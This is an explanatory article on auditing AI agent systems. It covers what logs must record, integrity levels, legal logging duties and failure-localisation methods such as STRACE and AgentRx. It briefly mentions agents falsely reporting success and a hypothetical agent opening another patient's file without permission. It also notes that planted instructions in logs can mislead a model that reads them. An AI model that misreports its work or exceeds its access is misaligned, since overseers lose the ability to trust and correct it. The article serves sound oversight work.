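# Finding and repairing errors in audited AI agent systems: knowledge graphs, tools and guardrails, or the model itself

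## What is an audited agent system, and what counts as an error in it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses a step, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a payment function) and uses the result to choose the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process orders. An audited agent system also records its runs so that someone else can later see what the agent did and check whether it followed its rules.

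In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Nian and colleagues argue that in most deployed systems, nobody can confidently determine what happened. Their goal is accountability, which means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened.

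A trace is the ordered record of one run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a trace of each session as a transcript file, by default on the user's machine. A trace becomes an audit log when other people can rely on it to reconstruct and check the run, which depends partly on who could have edited the file.

### The agent loop

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running, includes the example of a medical scheduling agent. A patient asks the agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain.

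The loop starts with the context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output. Here the context contains the clinic's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the patient's message. The model writes a reasoning step, such as "look for free slots first, cancel later", and then a tool call, which here is a structured request to search the calendar. The model can only request the use of a tool, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and the software around it has to execute the call. The calendar's response, a list of slots or an error message, is the tool return. The software adds it to the context and runs the model again.

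So far nothing outside the agent has changed, so the clinic could discard the run and start over. Booking the new slot, cancelling the old one and texting the patient are committed actions, because they change things outside the agent.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent might make hundreds of tool calls before the model ends the loop by writing a message to the user. Each new prompt within the loop repeats the previous one word for word and adds the latest output at the end, so a mistaken sentence from step 3 is still in the prompt at step 40. The mistake may disappear when the software condenses the history, which Codex does automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Anthropic warns that condensing in Claude Code may also lose instructions that a user gave only in conversation.

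### The model and everything around it

Nothing in that loop changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Only training or direct editing changes them. Everything in the system except the model is the harness: prompts, tools, memory, control flow, checks, permissions and logging. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) repeats the formula practitioners use, "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own products, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness by what it controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop.

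Researchers don't agree on what "harness" covers. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions that a system has to meet while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies. Without the fourth, the agent can still act, but nobody can tell whether it did what it claims. Macedo distinguishes this from an older sense, the evaluation harness, which runs a model on standard tasks and grades it from outside. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds recurring features across the literature but no single definition. Some researchers reserve "scaffold" for whatever developers assemble before the run starts, but this distinction breaks down in practice because the software keeps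 rebuilding that material as the agent works.

The broad sense of "harness", everything except the model, is more useful for tracing and repairing errors because it roughly separates what a customer can change from what only the model's owner can. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) even counts the choice of model as part of the harness, which fits this distinction because a customer can switch models without editing any weights.

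### Knowledge graphs, tools and guardrails, and who can change them

A knowledge graph stores facts or procedures as linked entities. The clinic's graph might link "Dr Weber" to "dermatology" and to "North Street branch", and the agent queries it to learn where to book. The system looks up these facts at run time and puts them in the context, rather than training the model on them. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its developer platform describes this arrangement for external knowledge bases in general, and says that the answer depends on the quality of both the stored material and what the lookup retrieves.

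A tool is an action that the agent can request, such as the calendar search or the function that sends a text message. A guardrail is a check outside the model that blocks, alters or escalates an input, an output or an action. The clinic could have one that blocks any cancellation until the calendar shows a confirmed replacement. Each permission rule in Claude Code, for example, allows a tool call, denies it or requires the user's approval, based on the tool's name and arguments and regardless of the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. A guardrail covers only what someone has set it up to check. Codex's sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access, applies to its built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

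The clinic can edit all three, but if it rents a closed model over the internet, it usually can't edit the weights. Anthropic's developer interface does not currently offer fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on additional data, although the company invites interested customers to ask. Anthropic has made at least one exception, opening Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service (*Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024).

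OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. It closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs, but their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models.

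A customer that rents a model doesn't control when it is retired either. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and after that the customer has to use a different model in its harness. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the weights as they are or train them further.

### What counts as an error

Wang and colleagues define an anomaly as any event before, during or after execution that disrupts the task or prevents the agent from completing it effectively. This deliberately broad definition covers problems that exist before the run starts, such as a request that is too vague, and problems found afterward, such as a software project that builds without errors but is full of bugs.

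In their version of the scheduling case, the agent cancels the old appointment first and then fails to find a new slot. Every tool call can still return a success code. Conventional monitoring looks for error messages, slow responses and broken sequences of calls, so it may find nothing to flag. In their second case, an expense agent takes a receipt through every stage in the right order but classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it.

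Defining errors by the task alone would miss violations committed while completing it. Suppose the scheduling agent opens another patient's file without permission, learns from it that a slot is about to come free, and books that slot. The first patient gets what she asked for. Wang and colleagues classify such cases as security anomalies, which are operations that violate access rules or policies. In their experiments, a run passes only if the result is correct and the agent did nothing unsafe on the way to it. An auditor needs to check both the result and whether the agent followed the rules. The second check can also have an outcome between pass and fail, which Nian and colleagues call undecidable. This happens when the record lacks a field that the rule depends on, so nobody can establish from it whether the agent complied.

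### Localisation, recovery and repair

Once somebody notices an error, there are three jobs to do, and they are easy to confuse.

Localisation, which many papers call failure attribution, means identifying the step and the component responsible for a failure. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which deals with agents that carry out long searches, defines the critical step as the earliest decision at which the failure mechanism becomes established, so that correcting it would make the right answer reachable again. Only the agent's own messages can be candidates, not tool returns. If the trouble began with a bad database result, an auditor who follows this definition must therefore name the decision in which the agent first relied on that result.

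Recovery means bringing the failed run, and the world outside it, back to an acceptable state. Repair is a lasting change that stops the same fault from recurring.

Suppose Dr Weber moved to the South branch in March and nobody updated the knowledge graph. In April the agent books a patient to see Dr Weber at North Street. When she arrives, the receptionist apologises and books her in at the right branch. That completes the recovery for this patient, but the graph still links Dr Weber to North Street, so the next patient gets the same wrong address. Correcting the entry, and perhaps whatever routine let it go stale, would be the repair, though it would not help the first patient.

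Wang and colleagues tested how far recovery alone can go. They wrote 32 small tasks, ran each three times, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. With no intervention, the final result was correct in 25% of runs. When an evaluator told the agent at the end only that it had failed, and let it try to fix the problem, that figure rose to 99%. The share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because a later correction cannot erase an action such as updating the wrong order. The researchers planted the faults by hand, so their figures don't show whether an error would recur later.

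Repair is meant to stop an error from recurring. Osmani advises treating an agent's mistake as a permanent signal rather than writing it off as a bad run and retrying. If the agent ran a destructive command, the engineer adds a hook, a script that runs automatically before a tool call, to block that command from then on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in production, reviewed 15 incidents and found that the audit in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them. It reports an 87% success rate for the guards added afterwards against repeats of the same class of incident. The sample is small and the team was grading its own work, but the gap is large, and it fits the purpose of repair, which is to deal with faults that somebody has already found.

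The terms used in the literature don't reliably distinguish these jobs. The "repair directive" in *SearchAuditor* revises what the agent does from the faulty step onward in that one run, so it is closer to recovery. Wang and colleagues use "resolution" for both rolling back a run and refining a prompt.

### Why these errors differ from ordinary bugs

Programmers usually fix a bug by reproducing the failure, tracing it to a line of code, changing the line and running the test again. Each of these steps is less reliable with an agent.

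The first difficulty is reproducing an error. A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Anthropic warns that even at a temperature of zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs. A failed run can therefore succeed on a second try with nothing changed, and a useless repair can look like a success. If a fault spoils one run in five, three reruns in a row will succeed about half the time without any repair (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Ordinary software also fails intermittently, especially where several processes run at once, but an engineer can often find the source of the variation and remove it, which someone renting a language model cannot do.

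An error's symptom can also appear far from its cause. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) gives an example from graph colouring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour. The model can invent connections that are not in the puzzle and then reason coherently from the wrong graph. The answer is wrong even though each deduction is valid, so the correction belongs at the input. In an agent, many steps and several components can separate the cause from the symptom. Wang and colleagues describe a refund workflow in which a change of data format in one agent causes failures in others downstream. The trace gives the order of events but, as Nian and colleagues point out, it typically records what each step did and not what the step relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connection.

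Much of the text in an agent's trace, including the reasoning steps and the final report to the user, also comes from the model whose behaviour is in question, whereas an ordinary program's log lines come from fixed code. Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and falsely report success. So an investigator who finds "appointment moved" in the trace still has to check the calendar.

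## What must the log record before an error can be found?

An investigator who checks the calendar can see that the appointment never moved, but she needs the log to find out why, and even a very long log can lack the one field she needs. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. Each condition supplies one part of that verdict: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected.

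| Condition | The auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of the relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record covers |
| Policy checkability | Is it possible to decide whether the run complied? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record |
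| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to signed |

The first condition also requires measuring record fidelity, the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. Counting logged actions alone can make an incomplete record look complete. Suppose the clinic's agent searches the calendar, books a slot, cancels the old one and texts the patient. If all four actions appear in the log, coverage is 1. But if reconstructing an action takes five fields (tool, arguments, return, time and approval) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4.

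Lifecycle coverage matters because an action can succeed after earlier attempts were blocked or revised. In one version of Nian and colleagues' email example, the agent first tries to send a different email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the sent email, this run looks the same as one in which nothing was blocked. Gaps in the log are also ambiguous, since a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but regard this as an open problem.

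Responsibility often runs in a chain from the user through one or more agents to a tool and an outside service, but logs tend to record only the last link. If agent A delegates a task to agent B, and B picks a third-party add-on that fetches sensitive data, a repair team that has only a log of B's call will look for the error in B.

### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Policy checkability applies to structural rules, which a program can check against recorded fields, such as "This tool requires the user's prior approval." The framework doesn't cover rules that aren't structural, such as "Do not disclose anything that could identify the customer."

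*Auditable Agents* proves in Proposition 1 that a structural rule is undecidable from a record if any field the rule requires is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule. This follows because deciding the rule requires all of those fields.

Suppose a clinic forbids its AI agent to cancel an appointment before the patient approves the cancellation. The log holds 10,000 cancellations, each with the tool name, arguments, return value and time, but it has no field for approvals. Nobody can tell from the log whether any of them complied, and another 10,000 entries of the same kind wouldn't help. If four of the clinic's ten rules depend on approval, an auditor can use the log to check compliance with at most six. Adding the field fixes this only for future runs, because later analysis can't recover approvals that were never recorded and left no other trace.

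The proposition holds in only one direction. A log with an approval field can still leave a rule undecided, because an approval recorded for Monday's cancellation does not show whether Tuesday's was approved. The log must include the field for each action the rule covers.

### Four levels of integrity

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels:

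- At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. An ordinary transcript file on a user's own machine belongs here.
- At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so changing one entry breaks every later link.
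- At level 3, the system also signs entries or batches with a private key, and an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

Even level 3 has limits. Signing a log in June can't show that nobody edited it in May. A company that holds its own signing key could also rewrite the log and sign it again undetected, unless it has already given someone else a copy of the hashes. And a signature protects whatever the software wrote, including a false report of success.

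### Evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they built. The first comes from scanning the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept unvalidated input from the model.

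These findings concern security and don't measure logging. The argument linking them to logging is that a system that doesn't validate its tool inputs is unlikely to keep trustworthy records of its actions. That's plausible, but only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. The paper treats the 617 as a conservative lower bound, but they look more like warnings that still need checking.

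The second result shows that delay is a weak reason not to log tool calls. Aegis, a firewall for tool calls, intercepts each call before it runs. It scans the arguments, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, these steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

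Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 calls in a task would trigger three or four false alarms. Any call that waits for a person takes far longer than 8 milliseconds. The records also identify the immediate executor more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it.

The third set of experiments tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, and an auditor who holds the keys can use it to identify which agent wrote each part of the final text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units of text that models produce, to the right agent. When every agent identifier was removed, agent-level attribution was 22% to 24%, too low to support assigning blame, though the comparison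 methods reached only 0% to 4%. The method must be in place before the run and requires control over how the model picks its words, which a customer renting a closed model usually lacks. It can't check rules or restore missing fields.

Nobody has yet combined these pieces. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system, and they examined no commercial systems.

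### Full traces and output-only traces

A fuller record should also make the fault easier to find. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, using 220 failed runs they collected from three agent systems working on general assistant tasks and software problems. Experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, roughly the point after which the run could no longer succeed. Language models then tried to identify both, with different parts of the trace withheld. In the main tests, the models also had a reference result, such as the task's correct answer.

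The results below are for a model that could navigate the trace and look up fields as needed. "Metadata" here means the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system design.

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline 76% improvement in finding the step is relative, but the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Even with the full trace, the model was wrong about the step in seven runs out of ten. A simpler method that reads the whole trace at once showed a similar gap, 28% against 16%. Removing the inputs, the text each component received before it acted, causes most of the loss in step-level accuracy.

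In the case of the clinic's outdated knowledge graph, an output-only trace contains the decision to book Dr Weber at North Street, but without the input, the investigator has to guess whether to repair the graph or the model. If the input shows that the graph returned "North Street", the graph is at fault. If it shows "South branch", the model misread or ignored a correct fact, and editing the graph would not help. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in an earlier benchmark that records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of them.

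The experts' labels are somewhat uncertain. When the experts first judged the decisive step independently, their agreement score was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled the uncertain cases together. The study also covers only three systems. Still, the effect appears with both methods and has an obvious explanation.

### Fields that make a step reconstructable

Chen and colleagues captured their traces with a layer of software that intercepts every request to the model and every response, so they didn't have to modify the agents. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, approach the problem from security. They want an investigator to be able to distinguish an attack through injected instructions from an honest mistake or a malicious add-on, which requires a record of where each input came from and what authority the agent used. Their paper is a design proposal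 and contains no measurements. Combining these requirements with those of Nian and colleagues gives a practical list for each step:

- The exact prompt as the harness sent it, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and any condensed history. The conversation on the user's screen may contain a sentence that the harness had already dropped.
- The model's complete output, including any recorded reasoning, although that reasoning may not be the real cause of what the model did.
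- The arguments of each tool call and the full return, with its status and any error message.
- The versions of the model, prompt, tool and knowledge graph. If somebody corrects Dr Weber's entry in May, an investigator who queries the graph in June will find the right branch and won't understand April's booking.
- Guardrail decisions and approvals, including who approved what and which permissions the agent was using.
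- Retries, fallbacks and blocked attempts, each as a separate entry.
- State changes, such as the calendar entry before and after the action. A success code shows only that the call went through.
- A time and an identifier for each step, with a link to the step or agent that started it.

Versions are also needed to run the task again. When Chen and colleagues supplied a working copy of the agent system along with the trace, accuracy at finding the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

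Existing logging methods cover this list unevenly. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less often keep reasoning or permissions. Software can observe a tool call directly, but somebody has to decide to attach the permission that allowed it. Logging methods also record handovers between agents inconsistently. Most methods record from inside the harness, where the most context is available, and only a few also observe the boundary, where tool calls and network traffic leave the system. An investigator who suspects that an agent falsely reported success needs records from both places.

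### OpenTelemetry's conventions are still unfinished

If the clinic's agent, calendar and messaging service come from three companies, their logs will be hard to join unless the logs use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing shared field names for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and links to the operation that started it.

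OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have grown quickly. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools), and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, which could hold a knowledge-graph lookup. The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August that repository had no official release and the conventions were still marked "Development", according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

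Because OpenTelemetry's conventions are unstable, an auditor can find the same fact under different names. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but the transition plan in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lets existing logging software keep using the older version by default. A search for the new name would then miss records that use the old one, and a rule that depends on the field would look undecidable even though the log contains the data. Teams can adopt the conventions now, but they should store the version number with every trace.

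### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These include some systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its operation. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider to keep any of these logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

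These duties, which belong to Chapter III of the Act, don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of that chapter's high-risk obligations from their original date of 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery.

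For most systems, Article 12 specifies what the logs are for but not which fields they must contain. A company could therefore keep six months of logs and still lack the approval field that its own rules depend on. Providers and deployers are also each required to keep only the logs under their own control, and an investigator may need both sets.

International expert recommendations from 2026, written specifically for agents, go into more detail and treat auditability as a separate principle. Under them, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions both during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and connect them to alerts. In systems with several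 agents, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the records coherent. These recommendations are much closer to what an investigator needs, but they carry no penalties.

### Privacy, storage and secrets

The exact prompt is among the most useful fields and also the bulkiest. Because every prompt repeats the one before, the total grows with the square of the number of calls. If an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final prompt has 200,000 tokens, but all 200 prompts together have about 20 million. At roughly four characters per token, that's 80 megabytes of plain text for one run. Saving only what each call added takes less than 1 megabyte, and an auditor can still rebuild the prompts exactly, as long as the harness also logs every time it condensed the history.

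Privacy problems are harder to solve technically. The clinic's full traces would contain patients' names, appointments and medical reasons. Under data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, organisations must collect no more personal data than they need, and Nian and colleagues accept that comprehensive audit records can conflict with this. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but don't establish which of these leaves enough evidence for an audit. Redaction can recreate the missing-field problem. If the clinic deletes patient identities from its log, nobody can check whether the agent opened the wrong patient's file. Replacing each name with a consistent code would still allow that check. Deletion requests are also a problem for hash chains, because removing an entry breaks the links after it. The clinic could avoid this by storing the personal text separately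 and putting only its hash in the chain.

Logs may also capture passwords and access tokens from tool arguments and returns, and Li and colleagues list leakage through logs among the weaknesses of deployed agents. The harness needs to remove these values before it writes the entry, because a tamper-resistant log is hard to edit later. Li and colleagues also warn that text planted by an attacker can distort a log and persist in long-term storage, where later sessions may reuse it. If a team asks a language model to read the trace and find the fault, that model may receive the same malicious instructions that misled the first one.

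## How is a failure traced to a tool return, a reasoning step or a committed action?

Even with a complete log, an investigator has to work out which entry caused the failure. The example below is invented, but its faults are common.

A shop's refund agent pays a customer $240 for an opened headset 21 days after delivery. The shop refunds opened goods within 14 days of delivery and unopened goods within 30. The log has eight steps: the customer's request, an order lookup, a policy retrieval, the model's reasoning, a guardrail check, the payment, a message to the customer, and the closing of the case. The guardrail is a second model call instructed to compare every refund with the current policy, which it can look up itself.

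- In Variant A, step 3 returns a superseded rule that gave customers 30 days for opened goods too.
- In Variant B, step 3 returns the current rule, but at step 4 the model applies the limit for unopened goods.
- In Variant C, the customer writes on day 10, so the refund is due. The payment request at step 6 times out, the agent system sends it again, and the customer receives $480.

In A and B, the guardrail relies on the limit quoted at step 4 instead of looking it up, and lets the payment through.

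| Step | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Order lookup | Opened, day 21 | Opened, day 21 | Opened, day 10 |
| 3. Policy retrieval | Opened: 30 days (version 6) | Opened: 14 days; unopened: 30 days (version 7) | Same as B |
| 4. Reasoning | "Day 21 is within the 30-day limit" | "Day 21 is within the 30-day limit" | "Day 10 is within the 14-day limit" |
| 5. Guardrail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
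| 6. Payment | One request for $240 | One request for $240 | Two requests for $240, the first timed out |

A and B contain the same reasoning and the same payment, and differ only in the return at step 3 and its version number. The investigator should also read the query that produced the return. If the model mistakenly queried last year's policy, the tool answered that query correctly and the error is the model's.

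In Variant C, someone who reads one timeout and one success in the agent's log could easily count one payment, while the payment service's own records show two. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time, so the first payment may have gone through. If the log contains new model output between the two requests, the model probably chose to try again; if it doesn't, the harness retried automatically. If both requests carried the same identifier, the payment service could have recognised the second as a repeat.

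### Working backwards from the payment

*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes STRACE, a system that rewrites agents' prompts after failures. STRACE traces each failure backwards to decide which prompt to rewrite.

STRACE first uses a language model to read the agent's code and map its modules and the dependencies between them. A data dependency means that one module uses something another produced, and a control dependency means that one module decides whether another runs or which tool it uses. Starting from the visible failure, STRACE follows both kinds of dependency backwards and drops every step that could not have influenced the failure. A language model then reads the remaining steps and looks for the first departure from the intended logic.

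In the refund example, the payment has a control dependency on the guardrail, which allowed it, and a data dependency on the order lookup, which supplied the price. The guardrail used the limit from step 4, and step 4 used the tool returns from steps 2 and 3. The message and the closing of the case came after the payment, so the investigator excludes them and compares each remaining step's input with its output. In Variant A, step 4 follows correctly from its input, but the tool return at step 3 doesn't match the policy in force. In Variant B, step 3 is right, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. In Variant C, everything before the payment is right, so the fault is in step 6.

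Removing two steps out of eight saves little work, but the method helps more in long runs. In one of Chang and colleagues' cases, an agent that proves programs correct kept calling the same repair module until it ran out of time. The trace led back to a controller that had sent the task down an unsuitable repair path, although the repair module had seemed to be at fault. STRACE reassigned the failure to an earlier module in 12 of 25 failed traces.

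The evidence that those 12 reassignments were right is indirect. After STRACE rewrote the prompts, the share of tasks solved on that benchmark rose from 42.5% to 58.5%. But in a separate comparison, leaving out the backward tracing lowered the score by only two percentage points (from 56% to 54%), while leaving out the selection of representative failures lowered it by ten. Most of the benefit seems to come from selecting representative failures to learn from.

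Dependencies also narrow the search less when a single model does all the work, because each prompt contains the earlier ones, so step 4 technically depends on every step before it. STRACE requires access to the agent's code or harness, but not to the model's weights.

### Checking every step against constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the beginning of the run instead. The system, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, converts the log into a common format and has a language model write constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should meet. Some constraints cover the whole run and come from the tool descriptions and any policy document. One example, from Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, is a ban on deleting data without the user's confirmation. Other constraints apply to a particular step and come from the task and the run so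 far. In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint that checked this number against a count of the options in the tool return.

Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the refund agent, the guard could be "this step pays a refund for opened goods" and the assertion "delivery was at most 14 days ago". AgentRx checks the assertion only where the guard is true, using code for structured fields and a language model for conditions that need interpretation. It writes each violation and the evidence for it into a validation log. Another model call then reads the trace, the violations and a checklist of yes/no questions, and names the critical step and the type of failure. This judge can overrule a violation if the context explains it.

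AgentRx could catch Variant B by comparing the limit used at step 4 with the one returned at step 3. It could catch Variant C with a constraint that total refunds must not exceed the price. Variant A is harder to catch because constraints derived from the run would use the same 30-day limit, so every step would pass. Somebody would have to supply the current policy separately, but two of the three agent systems that Barke and colleagues used to develop their categories came without a policy document.

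The nine categories grew out of annotators' notes on failed runs. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example in a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones | It pays without the required check |
| Invention of new information | It adds, alters or omits facts without support | It claims that the headset is unopened |
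| Invalid invocation | It sends a malformed tool call | The payment request lacks an order number |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It reasons wrongly from a tool's result | Variant B |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstands the goal and plans for the wrong one | The customer wanted an exchange |
| Under-specified user intent | Information needed for the task is missing | The customer bought two headsets and didn't say which one |
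| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user asks | The customer wants cash by post |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks the agent | A login page blocks the order lookup |
| System failure | A tool is unreachable | The payment service is offline |

Misreading a tool's output was the critical failure in roughly a fifth to a third of the runs in each of the four groups in Barke and colleagues' benchmark of 170 failures.

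Variants A and C fit the scheme less well. The timeout in C is a system failure, but the shop lost money because of the retry, and there is no category for a harness that retries when it shouldn't. In A, the tool returned a result without an error and the model read it correctly, so none of the nine categories applies. The judge can answer "inconclusive" and supply its own label, but the scheme still lacks a category for outdated facts, which are among the faults a team would most want to find when deciding whether to correct its knowledge graph.

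The judge can also mistake a real violation for the cause of the failure. In one run, the coordinating agent treated a failed PDF download as successful and planned its next steps on that basis. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety block that occurred much later, at step 51, but that block was a result of the earlier error.

### Three definitions of the responsible step

STRACE looks for the first departure from the intended logic, while AgentRx looks for the first failure that the run can't recover from. Two investigators can therefore agree on what happened and still blame different steps. Three definitions of the step at fault are in use. In the formulas, F(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds.

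**The first mistake** is the earliest step that is wrong, whether or not it mattered:

t₁ = min { t : step t is wrong }

**The earliest decisive correction** comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They imagine replacing a mistaken step with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and letting the later steps adjust. If τ[t] is the run with step t corrected, then:

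t₂ = min { t : F(τ) = 1 and F(τ[t]) = 0 }

**The point of no return** is the definition that Chen and colleagues use in their benchmark of full traces. It is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation c fails:

t₃ = min { t : F(steps 1 to t, followed by c) = 1 for every feasible c }

Applied to the refund agent, these give:

| Case | First mistake | Earliest decisive correction | Point of no return |
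|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Variant A, plus a harmless slip at step 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Variant B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Variant C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In Variant A, the outdated rule is the first mistake, and replacing it with the current one would have led the agent to refuse the refund. But the failure was not yet inevitable at step 3, because the guardrail could still have stopped the payment. Chen and colleagues state that when a component is meant to catch an error and misses it, the responsible step is the one where it missed it. The second row adds a trivial slip, such as recording the headset's colour wrongly, which becomes the first mistake even though correcting it would not change the outcome.

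Zhang and colleagues wrote their formula for agents' actions, and the table extends it to tool returns. *SearchAuditor* excludes tool returns as candidates, so it would trace the failure in Variant A to step 4, although the model did nothing unreasonable at that step with the rule it was given.

Annotations of real runs differ in the same way. In one run in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the label places the error at step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't access some documents. Barke and colleagues place it at step 33, after the coordinator had switched to a file-reading agent, which tried to open a file at an invented location. Both labels may be right by their own definitions, since a successful download at step 3 might have made step 33 unnecessary.

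Barke and colleagues also define the critical failure in two ways: as the "first unrecoverable failure" and as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In Variant A, the first definition points to the guardrail at step 5, while the second points to the outdated rule at step 3, because the run never recovered from it.

"Inevitable" is also hard to apply literally, because a run could nearly always still recover by luck until the money has been sent. People who label runs have to decide which recoveries they could reasonably have expected.

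For the shop, the list of faults matters more than the choice of definition. Step 3 points to the policy store and step 5 to the guardrail, and both need repair. The outdated rule would mislead the agent again, and a guardrail that relies on step 4 also lets Variant B through.

### Testing a suspected cause by replay

Reading a log suggests which step caused a failure, and replay is a way to test that. *VERSE* (2026), which reran recorded failures of coding agents, found that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. A replay changes one thing and runs the task again from that point. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five possible changes: sample the model's decision again, force a particular action, replace a tool return, edit the history, or switch to another model.

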